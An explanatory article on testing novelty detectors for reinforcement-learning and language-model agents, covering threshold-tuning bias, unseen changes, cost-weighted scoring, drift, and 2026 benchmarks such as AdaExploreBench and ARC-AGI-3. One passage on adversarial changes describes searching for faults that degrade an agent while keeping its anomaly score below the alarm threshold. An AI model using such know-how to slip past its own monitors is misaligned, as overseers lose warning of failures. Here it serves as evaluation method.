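Designers can prepare a detector for published novelties such as NovGrid's, and tuning a threshold can unintentionally have a similar effect. Zollicoffer and colleagues tuned PP-MARE separately for each environment, and its threshold ranged from 0.5 in Freeway to 7 for a walking robot. RIQN's threshold varied by a factor of a million. If the tuning used the same novelties as the test, both detectors had help they wouldn't have against an unforeseen change, and their real performance would be worse than the published results.

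Picking the best of many settings also inflates scores by luck. Suppose each of twelve thresholds would detect half of all novelties in the long run, and a tester runs each one on 40 fresh trials. The best of the twelve would score about 63% on average.

Some foreknowledge is unavoidable because someone has to create the novelties. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge the risk of experimenter bias and point out that they developed their methods before choosing Atari and DeepMind Control as sources of altered environments. This is a reasonable defence of the methods, but it doesn't apply to the tuned thresholds.

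A tester without a separate evaluation team can still hold back whole kinds of fault from tuning. For example, the designer could tune the detector on sensor noise and changed gravity, then freeze it before anyone tests it on delayed readings or a jammed engine. Holding back only some severities of the same fault is a much weaker check. If the suite is public, the tester can also write a few private novelties of similar difficulty and see whether the score drops.

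### Changes the agent never encounters

When lava became harmless in another of Balloch's experiments, PPO and WorldCloner took more than 25,000 steps to react, and DreamerV2 had not found the shortcut after 2.5 million.

DreamerV2 trains its policy on outcomes that its world model predicts, and the model kept predicting that lava was harmful. The old route still led to the goal, so the agent had no reason to try the lava and collected no evidence against this prediction. Balloch suggests that PPO and WorldCloner found the shortcut because their policies kept varying slightly.

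DreamerV2's records looked the same with the safe lava as they would have in the normal world, so no detector that read only those records could have done better than guessing. But this still counts as a miss for the agent as a whole, because the agent could have tested the lava.

Whether an agent should run such tests is less clear. Balloch's agents earned about 0.972 per episode on the old route and 0.991 on the shortcut, a gain of 0.019. In the normal world, stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward, so one test forfeits as much reward as the shortcut would gain in about 51 episodes. An agent that tested the lava once every 1,000 episodes would lose 0.1% of its reward and discover the change after about 500 episodes on average. That seems worthwhile in a gridworld, but not for a robot that the test might destroy.

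Two extra runs can separate the agent's part in a miss from the detector's:

- **Replay the trials in the normal world.** With the same seeds and a frozen policy, the tester can count how often the change made any difference to what the agent observed. If this happened in 40 of 100 trials and the detector raised a correct alarm in 36, the tester can report 36% for the agent as a whole and 90% for the detector.
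- **Force the encounter.** A script can walk into the lava in both worlds while the detector reads the record. The detector should give safe lava a higher anomaly score than deadly lava. If it gives both a high score, it is probably responding to the unusual action instead of the changed rule.

### Harmless and lethal changes

SAIL-ON's three detection scores give every novelty the same weight. Suppose two detectors are tested on the same 100 trials, 80 with a harmless change and 20 with a lethal one. Each alarm stops the agent, and neither detector raises an alarm before the change occurs.

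| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless changes detected | 80 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Lethal changes detected | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| CDT | 84% | 60% |
| Total cost if a stop costs 1 and a missed lethal change costs 100 | 1,684 | 60 |

Detector A has the better CDT, but almost anyone would prefer detector B. Balloch also warns that harmless changes can disrupt agents that respond to every change without considering its effect.

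There are good reasons not to build one set of harm estimates into a benchmark, though. The harm depends on the agent and its job, and a harmless change can be a useful warning. A freshly painted wall doesn't affect a delivery robot, but it may mean that builders are about to block the corridor. Equal weights at least make it clear that nobody has estimated the harm.

A tester can instead publish the measured harm of each novelty and calculate the total cost for several different prices. This works especially well if the detector reports a probability, p, that a harmful change has occurred, as SAIL-ON's agents did for novelty in general. If an unnecessary stop costs F and a missed change costs M, stopping is worthwhile when

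p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed change does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the agent should stop whenever the probability of a change is above about 1%. If the two are equally harmful, it should stop only above 50%. These thresholds work only if the probabilities are accurate, so the tester should also check that a change has occurred in about 10% of the cases where the detector reports a 10% probability.

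### Gradual, reversing and adversarial changes

Most of the tests described so far use one abrupt change that lasts until the end of the trial. The tester therefore knows exactly when the change begins, and results are easier to compare. The main exceptions are the drifting sensors in the control suites. Balloch notes that a series of small, sudden changes can approximate a gradual one.

Slow change is a particular problem for detectors that keep updating their baseline. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a reading differs by more than 1 from the average of the previous 50. If a sensor's error grows by 0.01 per step, the difference settles at about 0.26, so the drift never triggers an alarm. After 1,000 steps the error is 10, which would trigger an alarm immediately if it appeared all at once. To find this weakness, a tester can introduce the same total change in one step, over 100 steps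 and over 1,000 steps.

Changes that later reverse could be more dangerous than lasting ones. Balloch tested lava that became safe and lava that became deadly, but in separate experiments. If lava became safe and then deadly again in one trial, an agent that had learned to take the shortcut across it would walk into deadly lava, while an agent that never found the shortcut would be unaffected. CDT can't score such a trial because it counts only the first alarm. The tester would have to score each change separately and let the detector withdraw its alarm when the world returned to normal.

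An adversary can also choose a novelty for its effect on a particular agent. Holder and colleagues mention cyclic attacks on Go programs, in which an opponent uses an unusual strategy that a strong program handles badly. They note that the program's falling performance helps reveal the novelty, but that the program has difficulty adapting because it has little experience of the strategy. A more careful adversary might also try to avoid detection. A tester could imitate this by searching a range of faults for the one that reduces the agent's reward the most while keeping its anomaly score below the alarm threshold.

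### From simulators to working systems

A good score in a simulator is weak evidence that a detector will work on a robot. Zollicoffer and colleagues write that real-world experiments are often infeasible, so researchers must use virtual substitutes. The underwater robot that kept reporting discrepancies in the sea is only one case, but it suggests that false positive rates may not carry over well from simulators to the real world.

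Novelties are also much rarer in normal use than in a benchmark. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 95% of days with a novelty and 2% of normal days. If half the days in a test have a novelty, about 98% of its alarms are correct. If a novelty occurs on only one day in 1,000, fewer than 5% are correct, and operators might soon ignore the alarms.

Simulators are still useful for ruling out detectors, because a detector that can't find a jammed engine from perfect readings is unlikely to find it from noisy ones. Before relying on the detectors that pass, a tester can run them on the real system without acting on their alarms, and have people check what caused each alarm. The tester can then introduce a few safe faults, such as tape over part of a lens or a known extra weight, and see whether the detectors rank in the same order as they did in simulation.

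Tests of software agents can be more realistic because the test environment can run the same kinds of programs the agents would use in practice.

### What is new to a language model

Experimenters often can't inspect a language model's training data, so they can't be sure that a changed rule is new to it. For example, the data might include a game guide that describes a blue key opening a yellow door. Recent tests avoid this problem by comparing the change with something narrower than all of the model's training.

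*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) defines novelty relative to what the agent has learned in the current session. The agent handles a series of cases in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity, choosing one of four actions each time. A hidden rule determines which details of a case matter and in which direction. The agent can try out invented cases, called probes, to learn the rule. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. A new detail replaces one of the relevant ones, and the effect of a third reverses.

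In the table, accuracy is scaled so that random choices score 0% and perfect ones score 100%. Repeated probes are earlier probes that the agent tried again after the change. Change recognition is an F1 score for identifying what changed.

| Model | Accuracy | Repeated probes per episode | Change recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 10.3 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 7.0 | 47.6% |
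| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 16.0 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37.7% | 5.5 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 0.7 | 10.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 0.1 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.3% | 1.0 | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 0.2 | 6.3% |

Repeating an old probe is the most direct way to check for a change, since a different result means the rule has changed. The four models that averaged about one repeated probe or fewer all scored below 14% on recognition. They may have missed the change partly because they didn't look for it, much as DreamerV2 never tested the lava. But more checking didn't always improve recognition, as DeepSeek's results show.

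Wang and colleagues stress that the top four models rank in the same order on accuracy and change recognition. This seems to conflict with SAIL-ON's finding, but a stronger model could do better at both without one causing the other. Their other results suggest that the two are only weakly linked. Keeping the rule fixed raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points but barely affected GPT-6 Sol's, although the two models' recognition scores differ by only about 3 points.

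To score change recognition, the researchers asked each agent to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end, then compared the answers. This also isn't a detection score, because an agent that noticed its results getting worse but couldn't explain why would score badly. The test has no alarm, so it can't measure detection delay or false positives.

### Changes to tools and files

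Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, compare the change with the assumptions behind a working solution. Their agents complete tasks by typing commands at a computer terminal. An automated pipeline called AGNI finds something a successful solution relied on and changes it. For example, a folder where the solution saved a file might become read-only. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original solution now fails and a revised one succeeds.

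Averaged over seven models, success fell from 84% to 53% on the first of three sets of tasks, from 64% to 38% on the second, and from 56% to 40% on the third. Skill at the normal tasks didn't reliably predict how well a model would cope. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash started lower, at 89.4%, and fell only to 74.2%.

Singh and colleagues found that agents often encountered evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause. Weaker agents tended to repeat an approach that had failed, or stop early. These findings concern diagnosis and adaptation, and the success rates alone don't show whether an agent noticed the change. Every change breaks the original solution, so the test leaves out harmless and helpful changes.

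They also ran a version in which the instructions tell the agent what has changed but not what to do about it. If an agent succeeds on 80% of normal tasks, 50% of altered ones and 70% of altered ones when told about the change, disclosure recovers 20 of the 30 lost percentage points. In their tests, disclosure recovered a substantial share of the loss. But it tells the agent both that something has changed and what the change is. A tester could add a version that says only that something has changed, to measure how much that warning helps by itself.

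*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gives agents several tools that can do the same job, then changes which ones are reliable without telling the agents. A matching control session without the change helps separate its effect from an agent's ordinary variation. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns. Less capable models often left out the reliable tools, while the strongest kept using them alongside the others. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) changes a causal rule after a set number of successes, and the agent has to learn the new rule from scratch.

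In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. When the opponent changed strategy midway, the models adjusted within a few rounds, although the paper concludes that they adapt less well than people.

An agent's actions can still be a poor guide to what it has noticed. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in environments that contained ready-made solutions to their tasks. In over 90% of attempts at one set of tasks, AppWorld, agents saw documentation for a command that returned the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. The researchers attribute this to a lack of curiosity, but some agents may have noticed the command and avoided it because using it looked like cheating.

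The simplest way to find out whether an agent has noticed a change is to ask it. After each step, a tester can copy the session, ask the copy for the probability that something has changed, and then discard the copy so that the question doesn't influence the original agent. The tester should ask the same question in sessions with no change, because a model may report a change just because someone asked. The tester could then calculate a false positive rate and a detection delay from the answers, as for other agents.

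### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. According to The Decoder, the agent's score on each level depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people, later levels count for more, and beating the human standard earns no extra credit. The benchmark measures how well an agent learns something new, but the agent doesn't have to report that anything is new. Each game is unfamiliar from the first move, so there is no normal period before the novelty begins.

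When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. At that time, the official leaderboard did not allow custom-built harnesses (software that connects a model to the game). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists results obtained with either of two harnesses. Standard carries forward notes that the model selects. Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

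The two harnesses therefore give a model different records of its earlier play. This difference would probably matter in a novelty test, because an agent can't detect a rule change if it has lost its record of the old rule. Testers should use the same harness for every model they compare and publish its details.

Scores on the benchmark's public games also show the effect of knowing the games in advance. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known environment with a hand-built harness, when its official score was below 1%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho with 100% on the public demonstration games in July 2026. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one successful entrant in a 2026 competition found the public games an unreliable guide to leaderboard scores.

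A tester could turn a game of this kind into a novelty test by letting the agent play until it completed several levels reliably, then changing one rule without notice. Some of the community systems already have mechanisms that could detect the change. Tycho can build a working model of the game as a program, and another entry, Retrodict, checks each proposed rule against everything it has recorded. If a rule that fitted every earlier move fails, the system could report a change before looking for a new rule.
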